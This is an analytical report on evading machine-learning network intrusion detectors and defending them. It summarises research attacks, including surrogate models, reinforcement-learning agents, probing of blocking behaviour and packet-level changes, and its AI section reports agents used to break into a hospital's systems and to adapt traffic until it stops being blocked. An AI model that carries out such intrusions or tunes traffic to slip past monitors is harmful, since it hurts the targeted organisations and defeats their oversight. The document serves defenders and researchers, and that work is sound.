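The table gives some of the F1 scores, in percent, for one of the models, an ensemble of small autoencoders. The NetFlow features come from a standard format for network monitoring, the CIC features come with the CIC collections, and the Kitsune features come from Kitsune, an earlier intrusion detector.

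| Attack | NetFlow features | CIC features | Kitsune features | KnowML features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web flooding tool, plain requests | 3 | 16 | over 99 | 97 |
| Same tool, long pauses between requests | under 1 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Same tool, requests that wait for replies | 0 | 0 | under 1 | 84 |
| Password-guessing tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | over 99 |
| Connection flood from many machines | 0 | 0 | over 99 | over 99 |

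The ensemble with the Kitsune features caught one mode of the web flooding tool almost perfectly and missed two others almost completely. Those features mostly track the volume and timing of traffic, which barely change when a tool sends requests slowly. The tool's author may have added the pauses to tie up the server for longer, but a user who picks a slow mode also evades detection, without needing to know there is a detector.

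Guo and colleagues don't say which modes are the tools' defaults, but an attacker could choose any of them without knowing anything about the models. Tool authors sometimes build in disguises, such as random padding that makes attack traffic resemble normal traffic. Someone who runs such a tool unchanged is still a script kiddie, so the defender can't assume a script kiddie's traffic will look crude.

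Detectors also failed when the number of attacking machines changed. With the CIC features, a different model, a Gaussian mixture that describes normal traffic as a set of overlapping bell curves, scored 75 percent on a connection flood from one machine and 0 percent on the same kind of flood from many. These features describe each conversation separately, and each conversation in a distributed flood can look harmless even though the total traffic reaching the victim makes the flood obvious.

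Testing one model on one set of features cannot establish Román's conclusion that no supervised classifier, meaning one trained on labelled examples, could have recognised Wednesday's attacks from the other days' data. Detectors that learn only from benign traffic avoid part of the problem because they need no examples of Hulk. Guo and colleagues' single autoencoder scored 90 percent on Hulk with the Kitsune features, although Hulk was among the attacks they used to choose its settings. The score depended heavily on the features, falling to 26 percent with the CIC features.

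The KnowML features only partly solve the problem. On password guessing in the 2017 CIC data, they scored 96 percent with the Gaussian mixture but only 22 percent with the ensemble of autoencoders. The researchers drew the features from tools for the same three types of attack they tested, so the results give little evidence of how well the features would work on other types. They did not study attackers who deliberately target the models, and left that for future work.

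### Whether AI assistance dissolves the profile

AI agents can now do much of the work that used to require more skill than a script kiddie has. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker gave an AI agent the target and asked it to find a way in, without telling it how to search or what to attack. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation handled database queries.

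In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by how concerning its use of AI was. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the score, and more people with low or middling skill were using AI during live intrusions as well as to prepare for them. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and better detection by Anthropic may explain part of the rise.

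*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, reports a marked rise since September in attacks using agent software that security testers had built for authorised work. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. It said the tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agents' activity is also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that this could change if future tools are built to prioritise stealth.

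This is good evidence of more and faster attacks, but it doesn't show that the agents can evade detection models. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4 percent of the banned accounts had sought help with "defense evasion", a broad category whose most common techniques included disguising malicious files (64.7 percent of accounts) and disabling or weakening security software (54.9 percent). Rewriting a program to get past a virus scanner doesn't necessarily change the number or timing of the packets it sends. Neither the NCSC's findings nor Anthropic's show whether the resulting traffic gets past a machine-learning NIDS.

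A greater volume of attacks causes more misses, even if no attacker tries to evade the detector. If malicious flows on the example network rise tenfold to 10,000 a day and recall stays at 99 percent, the detector misses 100 of them instead of 10. True alerts rise to 9,900 while false ones stay at about 10,000, so precision rises from 9 percent to about 50 percent. An alert is then more likely to be real, but analysts have nearly twice as many to handle.

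Persistence has a similar effect on a single target. If each attempt independently has a 99 percent chance of detection, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance that at least one goes unnoticed, but will also set off about 99 alerts. Persistence therefore helps the attacker most where nobody acts on alerts. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that misses one mode of a tool may miss it every time.

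AI most weakens the profile's assumption that the attacker uses ready-made tools. Johnson reports that analysts increasingly see attackers build new software for each target, which makes them harder to recognise by their tools. Signatures of known programs will catch fewer of these attacks, even when the attacker has never heard of the detection models. A team should therefore extend the control field to cover any traffic an agent produces without taking the models into account. The goal field can stay as it is, since NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change attackers' aims fundamentally.

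An attacker who tells an agent to study which traffic gets blocked and change the traffic accordingly now fits the evasive profile, even if they know little about networks. That instruction might take only one sentence. Lack of skill once kept script kiddies out of the evasive profile, but it is becoming less of a barrier, which is a reason to test for both profiles rather than merge them.

The NCSC's view of what AI can do has changed since November. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed a week later, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test network contained no planted flaw. The test involved breaking into a network rather than deceiving a detector, but the result makes slow patching much riskier.

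### The required response

Most of the response to a script kiddie doesn't involve machine learning. The NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent AI-assisted attacks. Patching comes first, because a tool built to exploit a flaw fails once the flaw is patched, whether or not the NIDS detects the attempt. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet.

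Signatures need no training data from the company's network and should handle known tools, including those the models miss. A team that drops signatures because the ensemble scores well on a benchmark would give up its most reliable defence against this attacker.

Rate limits directly restrict floods and password guessing. But a per-sender limit does little against a flood from thousands of machines, so the team also needs to limit the total traffic reaching a server. For logins, the team should count failed attempts rather than connections, since some tools try many passwords over one connection.

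Alert triage should group alerts by source and target, and rank a group higher when several independent detectors support it. Automatic blocking needs more caution, because at the false-positive rate in the worked example it could block 10,000 benign flows a day. For hospitals, Isidoro Román proposes 30 days in which a person approves each block, then temporary blocks with notice to the security team, and full automation only after the false-positive rate has proved acceptable at that site.

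The team should set a minimum detection rate and measure it on its own network. It can run several public attack tools in different modes against test machines, then mix the recorded traffic with the organisation's normal traffic. Román required at least 95 percent recall and 99 percent precision before accepting a model, but precision means little unless the test has a realistic share of attacks. The number of false alerts per day is easier to compare with the number the analysts can handle.

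The minimum should apply to each tool and mode separately. In Román's Wednesday data, a detector that caught every Hulk flow but missed every other attack would have had a recall of 91.5 percent. If a detector falls below the minimum for a tool, the team can add features, retrain on local traffic or cover the gap with a signature or a rate limit. Any of these is acceptable for this profile, because the organisation has to stop the attack but doesn't have to use a model to do it.

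## The evasive attacker who cannot see the models

An evasive attacker must alter the traffic so that it gets past the models and the attack still works. Because the attacker can't read the models or see the alerts, success depends on what an outsider can guess, imitate or infer.

### Evasion as a constrained problem

Call the original attack traffic t and the attacker's change a, so that the NIDS receives a(t). Software computes the features φ(a(t)), and the detector turns them into a score s and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold τ. The attacker looks for a change such that

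s(φ(a(t))) < τ

while the attack still works, every packet stays valid, and cost and exposure stay within budget. An attacker who knows s, φ and τ can treat this as ordinary optimisation. The evasive attacker has to guess all three.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises an influential version of these constraints by Pierazzi and colleagues. Their version covers which changes the attacker can make, whether those changes preserve what the traffic does and survive preprocessing, and whether the result looks plausible. They also introduced the term "side-effect features" for measurements that change only because the attacker changed something else.

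Delaying packets changes several features of a flow at once. Suppose the file copy sends 6,000 packets in a minute, one every 10 milliseconds. If the intruder doubles each gap, the flow lasts two minutes, and its packet rate and byte rate both halve. The intruder may have wanted only the lower byte rate, but a detector that treats long flows as suspicious could now give the copy a higher score.

The attacker must also avoid other changes that would stop the attack from working. A slow denial-of-service attack ties up a server by sending very little traffic, so padding its packets undermines the attack by raising the traffic rate. The packets must also remain valid. If the attacker alters a length field without altering the packet to match, the receiving machine discards the packet. Preprocessing can still erase a valid change, for example by rounding saved timestamps.

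Evasion hinders some attacks much more than others. *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel, 2026) let attackers add at most 100 kilobytes, 100 packets and 100 seconds to each flow. One of its automated attackers added about 28 seconds per flow on average. That delay matters little when copying a large file, but someone guessing passwords over 1,000 successive connections would need almost eight extra hours.

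The intruder's risk of being detected grows with each trial, because any failed change can raise an alert. The defender may then isolate the workstation before the intruder finds a change that works.

### Guessed features and blind changes

An outsider who guesses that a NIDS measures durations, packet counts and byte counts knows which parts of the traffic to change, but not in which direction or by how much. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that the attacker has to guess how the system prepares its features. They reject the label "black-box" for attackers who already know the feature set, although many studies use it that way.

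Some attackers may pad their packets at random instead of guessing. elShehaby and Matrawy consider such blind changes the most practical attack. They cite a 2024 study by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that altered raw packets this way without breaking the attack and assumed no feedback from the detector.

Some blind changes have no statistically significant effect on detection, and others make the traffic easier to detect. Without feedback, the attacker cannot tell which has happened.

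### A surrogate trained on similar traffic

A surrogate, trained on traffic from a compromised machine or a public dataset, lets the attacker experiment in private.

Domico and colleagues automated the search with reinforcement learning. The RL agent here is the attacker's tool, and its target is an ordinary detector that labels flows. The agent sees measurements of the traffic it sends and chooses how many bytes and packets and how much delay to add. Its reward is zero if the surrogate still detects the flow. Otherwise the reward is

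R = 1 − max(b/B, p/P, d/D)

where b, p and d are the added bytes, packets and delay, and B, P and D are their limits. An agent that fools the surrogate with 30 percent of its packet budget, and less of the other two, receives 0.7. It therefore learns to make small changes.

The researchers tested four types of detector on four public collections of flow records from enterprise, cloud and Internet-of-Things networks. The best agent evaded detection with 48.9 percent of malicious test flows, averaged over all the detectors. Average success in these tests ranged from 16 percent against boosted trees to 71 percent against a small neural network. These figures are for a white-box attacker, so they don't describe an outsider.

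The team then tested attackers who knew less. Success fell by an average of 19 percent when the attacker had traffic from the target network but not its model, and by 25 percent when the attacker had neither. Even with neither, attacks still succeeded about 20 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the target.

More traffic helped, with diminishing returns. The average white-box success rate rose from 44 percent with 100,000 training flows to 51 percent with a million. Domico and colleagues say a botnet in an enterprise network could capture 100,000 flow records in seconds. Even one compromised machine could therefore be valuable to an evasive attacker for collecting traffic, though a script kiddie would have no use for the data.

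The experiment's standard protocol gives the attacker an important advantage, because the victim model labels the flows that train the surrogate. An outsider who listens to traffic does not get these labels. They know which attack flows are their own, but a surrogate trained on the true labels may not reproduce the detector's mistakes, which evasion exploits. elShehaby and Matrawy find a similar problem in an earlier surrogate attack by Debicha and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

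The tests also altered flow records, not packets. The agent chooses extra bytes and extra packets separately, although every real packet adds at least the bytes in its header. An attacker could attempt similar changes by padding and waiting, but the success rates don't show that real traffic would produce the same records.

Once trained, the agent no longer needs the surrogate. It uses about half a megabyte of memory and takes less than six milliseconds per flow, so it could run on a cheap compromised device. Someone could package it as a ready-made tool. A person who ran that tool unchanged would know nothing about the models, but the traffic would still be evasive, so the defender should plan for it under this profile.

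### Feedback from blocked connections

Alerts normally go to the defender, but blocking can reveal the detector's verdict to the attacker. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this signal in NetMasquerade, an attack they present in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. They assume that the detector is in-line, so traffic must pass through it, and that it drops or slows whatever it classifies as malicious. The attacker sends harmless probes with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack and checks whether anything behind the detector replies.

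NetMasquerade uses a language-style model, trained on public benign traffic, to propose typical packet sizes and delays. A reinforcement-learning agent decides which packets to change and learns from whether the detector blocks the result. The attack needed at most ten modification steps per flow. Its success rate was above 96.65 percent across 80 scenarios with six detection methods, including methods designed to resist earlier evasion attacks. A prototype generates more than 4,000 altered packets a second.

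This is strong evidence that a yes-or-no signal can be enough, but the signal depends on how the organisation blocks traffic. The example NIDS receives a copy of each packet. If it responds by blocking the sender's address at the firewall, every later probe from that address fails, whatever its shape. The attacker then gets about one informative failure per address, though a botnet has many addresses. If the NIDS only raises alerts, the attacker learns nothing from the probes.

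Liu and colleagues argue that dropping individual flows is a common default because one address may serve many legitimate users. That is a good reason to avoid blocking whole addresses, but it means a team must choose between disrupting those users and giving an attacker cleaner feedback.

Other researchers look for signals that are harder to hide. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attack that makes small random changes to traffic and watches the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, packet losses and processing delay. Statistical tests then identify the traffic features that seem to cause a reaction. Altering those features reduced the recall of a random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, from 97 to 44 percent.

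An outsider would probably struggle to make these measurements, because reading the processor load of a NIDS server normally requires access to the server, and a NIDS that works on copied packets adds no delay to the original connection. elShehaby and Matrawy count this among the few potentially practical attacks, but they warn that the signals vary with network load and hardware, and that watching them for long increases the risk of discovery.

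The drop in reported precision from 97 to 48 percent raises another doubt. If the number of false alarms had stayed the same, missing more attacks would have lowered precision only to about 94 percent. The test therefore seems to have altered benign flows as well, which an outsider mostly cannot do.

### A bought copy of the product

An attacker who buys the same product as the target no longer lacks feedback. *DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one way to prepare an attack, along with subscribing to a cloud-based detector. The attacker records the product's verdicts on many inputs and trains a substitute model to reproduce them.

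*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes three measures of how good a substitute is. Accuracy is how often the substitute gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Transferability is how often an input crafted to fool the substitute also fools the target. An evasive attacker cares mostly about transferability, while someone who wants to resell the model would care more about accuracy.

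High fidelity can mean very little when attacks are rare. The detector in the earlier worked example flags about 0.1 percent of flows, so a substitute that called everything benign would agree with it about 99.9 percent of the time and be useless for planning an attack. A study of a stolen NIDS should therefore report agreement on malicious flows separately. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed attacks on image classifiers, so their measures are safer to apply to NIDSs than any success rates from those attacks.

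If the product learns from each customer's traffic, the attacker's copy and the target's installed system can also have different models and thresholds. An attacker who finds a change that works on the copy can still check it against the target only by sending traffic there, which carries the usual risk of detection.

### What the packet-level experiments show

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* explains that success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate what real traffic can achieve. Recent researchers have therefore tried to build attacks from packets. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent that rebuilds a flow one packet at a time. The agent sets each packet's header length, payload length, flags and the gap before it, and software recomputes the flow's features. This avoids contradictions such as an average packet length above the maximum.

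PLAA evaded detection in 92.78 percent of cases, averaged over six detectors and five kinds of attack from three public datasets. The denominator contains only flows the detector originally caught. For example, one neural network missed 5.1 percent of slow denial-of-service flows before any change. Another 86.5 percent of the original sample escaped after being altered, so the evasion rate was 0.865 / 0.949, or about 91 percent.

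You et al. say their attacker knows neither the features nor the model, but in training the agent observes the same flow statistics the detector uses, and its reward comes from the detector's classification probabilities. It can also try again when a flow fails. An outsider facing the example NIDS would have none of this help, so 92.78 percent is a poor estimate of that outsider's chances.

Preserving the attack is also a matter of degree. PLAA keeps the original content and penalises large changes in traffic rate. But when password-guessing traffic was altered to evade one of the neural networks, its rate differed from the original by 76 percent on average. If that difference was entirely a slowdown, the guessing would take about four times as long. The attack might still succeed, but the defender would have more time to notice it.

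DeepRed comes closer to a real intrusion. Its attacker is outside the network, knows nothing about the target's features, training data or model, and wants to control a compromised machine and copy data from it. The system uses a substitute model to find changes that could help evade detection, then applies them to working command traffic by padding packets or inserting new ones. Hajizadeh and colleagues tested the modified traffic against several detectors with different features and training data, and report that detection rates fell by up to 20 percent.

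| Study | Attacker's advantage | Data | Result | What the researchers altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domico and colleagues | Full knowledge in the headline test | Four public flow collections | 48.9% of malicious flows evaded detection | Flow records |
| You and colleagues | The detector's probabilities | Three public datasets | 92.78% of previously detected flows evaded detection | Packet properties, recombined into flow features |
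| Liu and colleagues | Whether the detector blocks each probe | 80 scenarios with six detection methods | Attack success rate above 96.65% | Packets, with a working prototype |
| Hajizadeh and colleagues | A substitute model | Traffic from their own attack exercises and benign activity | Detection rates fell by up to 20% | Working command traffic |

The studies used different detectors and measures, so their rates can't be ranked against each other. Still, the two highest rates come from attackers who receive the target's verdicts, and NetMasquerade achieved its rate with packets. Feedback may therefore matter more than whether the attacker works in feature space or with real traffic.

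### Are these attacks practical?

Sceptics doubt that attackers use such methods outside the laboratory. The title of a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues sums up their view: "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". The team worked with industry and, as elShehaby and Matrawy report, could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are expensive and bring little benefit for a NIDS.

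elShehaby and Matrawy set out the fullest version of the case. An attacker has to learn which features matter, choose a change, translate it into packets, handle the side effects and keep the attack working. A failure at any step can defeat the attempt. Someone with enough access to query the NIDS freely could use trial and error, and would have no need for sophisticated mathematics. They conclude that evasion attacks "remain impractical", but they also say that such attacks can harm a NIDS and that they found three potentially workable routes: blind changes, side channels and surrogates.

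Random search can replace gradients, which weakens the point about them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this argument for malware files, where an attacker can try random changes and keep the best one. Domico and colleagues' results support it for flow records, where random search evaded detection 58.7 percent of the time and a gradient method 58.9 percent, each with up to 1,000 queries per flow. The comparison isn't quite even, because the gradient method had to use surrogates against tree-based models. Both methods also need many responses from a model, so the question of feedback remains.

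The lack of known incidents is only modest evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful evasion raises no alert in the NIDS. Investigators do sometimes find an intruder by other means and recover the tools, so if attackers commonly carried trained evasion models, someone would probably have found one by now. The absence of gradient-based tools from incident reports is much weaker evidence against the use of simple padding and delays, which leave no distinctive tool behind.

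The newer packet-level work also answers one of the sceptics' objections. elShehaby and Matrawy say that studies of existing packet-based attacks do not evaluate whether the altered traffic is still harmful. Their review does not include DeepRed, which altered working command traffic, or NetMasquerade. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes another attack that chooses changes as packets leave the attacker's machine. The attack evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2 percent of the time.

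But the sceptics are right about much of the literature. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still alters normalised feature values and acknowledges that they may not correspond to any real flow. A security team that runs an in-line detector can reasonably give such results little weight and still take NetMasquerade seriously. For a NIDS that only monitors traffic and raises alerts, the modest losses in DeepRed are probably the better guide.

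### The required response

The team should favour features that are hard for an attacker to change. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a "Perturb-ability Score" that rates features by how easily an attacker can change them in real traffic, so that a team can select the resistant ones. Domico and colleagues found that adding bytes and packets did little to disguise malware communications, which they attribute to protocol behaviour that padding does not change. They suggest adding features from connection flags, domain-name queries and the opening exchange of encrypted connections.

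Whether a feature is hard to change depends on the attack. Many studies treat the replies in a connection as beyond the attacker's control, which is true when an intruder attacks a company's web server. But in the file copy, the intruder controls both the workstation and the outside server, so DeepRed lists the number of bytes sent back to the compromised machine among the features it can change. A team that relies on reply sizes for protection should check this case first.

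Some quantities are hard to disguise, even for an intruder who controls both ends of the connection. The intruder can slow a 10-gigabyte copy, but the data still has to leave the network. A daily total for each machine would show the transfer even if the intruder spread it over many inconspicuous flows. The intruder could compress the files or use several destinations and machines, but each precaution takes work and may create other evidence.

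Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data, labelled as malicious. In its standard form, the developer looks for model settings θ that minimise the expected value of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where L measures the model's error on input x with correct label y, and the maximum is over all allowed changes δ. The choice of allowed changes matters most for a NIDS. If they include impossible flows, the model spends effort on inputs no attacker can send. The team should generate examples from altered packets and confirm that the attack in them still works.

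This training takes longer and can reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic, as elShehaby and Matrawy note. It also protects mainly against the changes it includes. NetMasquerade got past detectors whose designers had tested or proved their resistance to other attacks, so a team should reserve some evasion methods for testing only.

Limiting feedback often takes less work than hardening the model. An organisation can keep scores and alert details away from outsiders and avoid responding to each suspicious flow separately. It can also delay a block so the attacker cannot easily tell which change triggered it. But a delay gives a real attack more time, so it suits suspected probing better than a transfer of sensitive files. Adding random noise to the model's scores does not help if the attacker never sees them.

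The defender can also watch for the probing itself. An attacker searching for a change that evades detection tends to send a series of similar flows with small differences, which the NIDS can look for by comparing flows from the same source over time. A patient attacker with many addresses can spread these flows over time and across addresses, so the NIDS should also compare flows from different senders to the same target. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) presents a defence against an attacker who infers verdicts from indirect signals such as latency.

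A separate detector can look for signs that traffic has been altered. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes two that examine the time between packets. One performed strongly even on altered traffic that had partly lost its changes when saved to a file. The tests covered only attackers who didn't know about these detectors. An attacker who kept the timing close to normal and changed other properties might avoid both, and the alarm thresholds may need to be adjusted for a new network.

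Other defences should not depend on the shape of the traffic. Logs on the workstation can show which program opened the files, and access records can show that an account suddenly read far more of them than usual. These may reveal the intruder even if every flow looks benign.

### Does frequent retraining help?

Retraining changes the model that the attacker has studied. Many altered flows only just cross the boundary between malicious and benign, so a small shift in that boundary can make the NIDS detect them again. The attacker may also need days to prepare, and the organisation could deploy a new model in that time.

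elShehaby and Matrawy tested this idea on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which divides its traffic by day. They trained three detectors: a neural network, a convolutional network (which looks for local patterns in its input) and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a weighted sum. Each day they retrained the detectors on a random sample that mixed new data with data from all previous days. The training data contained no altered attacks.

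The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's models and changed feature values directly. The researchers ran the attack against those models and the models from one and two days later. The table shows recall for one of three attack methods, the one that takes repeated small steps along the gradient.

| Detector | Before attack | Original model under attack | One day later | Two days later |
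|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Outdated knowledge clearly weakened this attack, though the neural network still missed about one malicious flow in seven on the last day. For the convolutional network, most of the damage came from false alarms on benign flows, which the researchers had also altered, rather than from evasion. Its accuracy fell to 58.4 percent while its recall stayed at 92 percent.

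After retraining, all the support vector machine's reported scores returned to their exact values from before the attack, for all three methods, which is suspicious. A linear model retrained partly on the same data would normally keep some of its old weights, and so some of its old weaknesses. Another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on this result.

The experiment covers only three days, and its attacker never updates the attack. The attacker also has exact gradients, the kind of knowledge that retraining makes obsolete fastest. The experiment did not test surrogate attacks or blind changes, which use no knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes. A surrogate attack might also lose little effectiveness, because it already has to work on a model that differs from the surrogate.

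Retraining can introduce new weaknesses. elShehaby and Matrawy cite work by Angioni and colleagues in which some inputs that a model had resisted succeeded after it was updated. Each new training set also gives attackers another chance to poison the data. A company has good reason to retrain as its normal traffic changes, but it should run the same packet-level evasion tests on each new model before deploying it, and keep the old model in case the new one does worse.

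## How combining several detectors changes evasion

Combining detectors can make evasion harder, but how much harder depends on the combination rule and on how often the detectors miss the same attacks.

### What the attacker must achieve under each rule

| Combination rule | When it raises an alert | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | At least two of three models label the flow an attack | Get two models to label it benign |
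| Any-alert | At least one model labels it an attack | Get all three to label it benign |
| Averaged scores | The average score reaches a threshold | Lower the average, perhaps by fooling one model very thoroughly |
| Learned combiner | A further model, trained on the members' outputs, labels it an attack | Change the outputs that the further model relies on most |

Majority voting and score averaging can give different results for the same attack. Suppose three detectors each give a score from 0 to 1, and the alert threshold is 0.5. If an altered attack scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, a majority vote raises an alert, but the average is only 0.43. If it scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the vote misses it, but the average of 0.57 raises an alert. Averaging also needs comparable scores. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is not a probability, so engineers have to rescale it, and the scaling they choose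 affects how much it contributes to the average.

A learned combiner gives most weight to the detectors that did best on its training data. If that data contained no altered attacks, the favoured detector may be easy to evade. Some insiders can read the combining rule, which an outsider usually has to guess.

### The arithmetic of three models

Suppose each of three models misses an altered attack with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, a majority vote fails with probability

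3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

and any-alert fails only when all three miss, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If the models always fail together, either rule misses as many attacks as a single model.

Raising an alert when any model flags a flow also increases false alarms. If three models each independently flag 0.1 percent of benign flows, together they flag 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 percent.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, always together | False alarms, independent | False alarms, always together |
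|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 20% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 20% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| Any-alert | 0.8% | 20% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

On a network with 10 million flows a day, the independent case produces about 30,000 false alerts daily under any-alert, 10,000 from one model and 30 under a majority vote. To bring any-alert back to 10,000, the team would have to limit each model's false positive rate to about 0.033 percent, and each model would then miss more attacks. A fair comparison of the rules therefore keeps the total number of false alerts the same.

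Even a little correlation between the models sharply raises the any-alert miss rate, the best figure in the table. If the models succeed or fail together on a tenth of altered attacks and independently on the rest, that rate more than triples, from 0.8 to 2.7 percent, while the majority vote's miss rate rises only from 10.4 to 11.4 percent.

A majority vote can also do worse than any of its members. Suppose each pair among three models misses a different tenth of all altered attacks, and there are no other misses. Each model then misses 20 percent, but the vote misses 30 percent. An any-alert rule never misses more than its best member does. Voting also makes strong attacks more successful. If each of the three models independently misses 80 percent of altered attacks, the vote misses 89.6 percent.

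### Why models fail together

An attacker who changes a feature changes the input to every model that uses it. If an intruder slows a file copy, both the boosted trees and the autoencoder receive the lower byte rate. A neural network that uses packet timings has different inputs, but the slower copy changes those too. Models trained on the same data also share its gaps and wrong labels.

An experiment by Zaro shows how much this can matter, even when attackers don't disguise their traffic. It left one type of attack at a time out of the training data, then measured how many flows of that type each model caught. All the models read the same flow features, and each had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The autoencoder trained only on benign traffic, so every attack was new to it.

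| Attack type absent from training | Boosted trees | Neural network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98% | 4% | 5% |
| Port scan | 10% | 6% | 18% |
| Password guessing | 4% | 0% | 0% |

For denial of service, an any-alert rule, which raises an alarm when any one model does, would still catch the 98 percent that the trees detect. A majority vote could catch at most 9 percent, because a second model would have to agree. For port scans, the any-alert rule could catch at most about a third of the flows, even if no two models detected the same one. Almost all the password guessing would get through under either rule. The three models differ in design about as much as the members of most ensembles, yet all three miss most of the port scans and password guessing.

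### How well altered attacks transfer

Alatawi used eight methods to alter malicious flows against a surrogate neural network, then tested the altered flows on fifteen detectors, including the surrogate. The three methods that transferred best had median success rates of 82 to 88 percent across the detectors. Two others averaged 53 and 47 percent, and the remaining three did worse.

The published recall figures mix altered attacks with unaltered ones. Subtracting the unaltered ones gives the approximate share of altered flows that each detector passed as normal:

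| Detector | Altered flows passed as normal |
|---|---|
| Surrogate neural network | 82% |
| Random forest | 71% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 52% |
| A second neural network | 32% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 25% |

The same calculation gives an average of about 56 percent over all fifteen detectors. That matches the paper's main text, so the 41 percent in its abstract is probably too low.

Model type was a poor predictor of transfer here. The second neural network resisted the changes much better than the random forest, although the attacker had prepared them on a neural network. The two kinds of boosted trees differed by a factor of two. A team that picks one model of each type still has to measure whether the models share weaknesses.

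Alatawi then combined the nine detectors that did best on unaltered traffic. A majority vote let through 60 percent of the altered flows, averaging the detectors' scores let through 55 percent, and a learned combiner let through 52 percent. LightGBM alone did far better than all three. Seven of the nine members were tree-based. Another was the surrogate, so the attacker had full knowledge of one member. Combining models that mostly make the same mistakes magnifies the differences between attacks. Against these ensembles, the two most successful methods evaded detection 98 and 95 percent of the time, while the evasion rates of two of the weaker ones fell to 13 and 9 percent.

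### Conflicting results for trees

Researchers disagree about whether tree-based models make good ensemble members. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the smallest changes tested, which were computed against a neural network, cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98 percent to about 27 percent but left the neural network's accuracy at 95.5 percent.

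Zaro found almost the opposite, using a stronger test. For each attack flow, a solver either found a permitted change that evaded the trees or proved that none existed. When changes could at most roughly double a typical feature, the solver proved that at least 99.8 percent of the tested flows could not evade the random forest. The result for boosted trees was slightly better.

The main difference is probably what the attacker may change. Zaro's attacker controls 42 of 82 features. The other experiment lets the attacker change any of its 30 features, including the flow's identifier and timestamp. It also counts confusing any two of its twelve traffic classes as an error, even when both are attacks and the model would still raise an alert.

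Zaro suggests, but does not verify, that the trees rely heavily on server replies and connection flags, which the attacker in that experiment can't change. If so, their robustness depends more on the features than on the trees, and it could disappear when an intruder controls both ends of a file copy. The alarm threshold may also have helped, since Zaro allows ten times as many false alarms as the worked example. A stricter limit would make evasion easier.

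### Tests against attackers who adapt

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combined defences for neural networks, including two whose parts were meant to complement each other. An adaptive attacker, who designs attacks with knowledge of the defence, defeated all three with small changes to the inputs.

Researchers next tried training the members to differ. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a 2019 ensemble by Pang and colleagues that was trained this way. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that the ensemble proved less robust than it first appeared in later tests that ran the attacks for more steps. These results are old and none comes from a NIDS, but they are a good reason to distrust an ensemble tested only with short, standard attacks.

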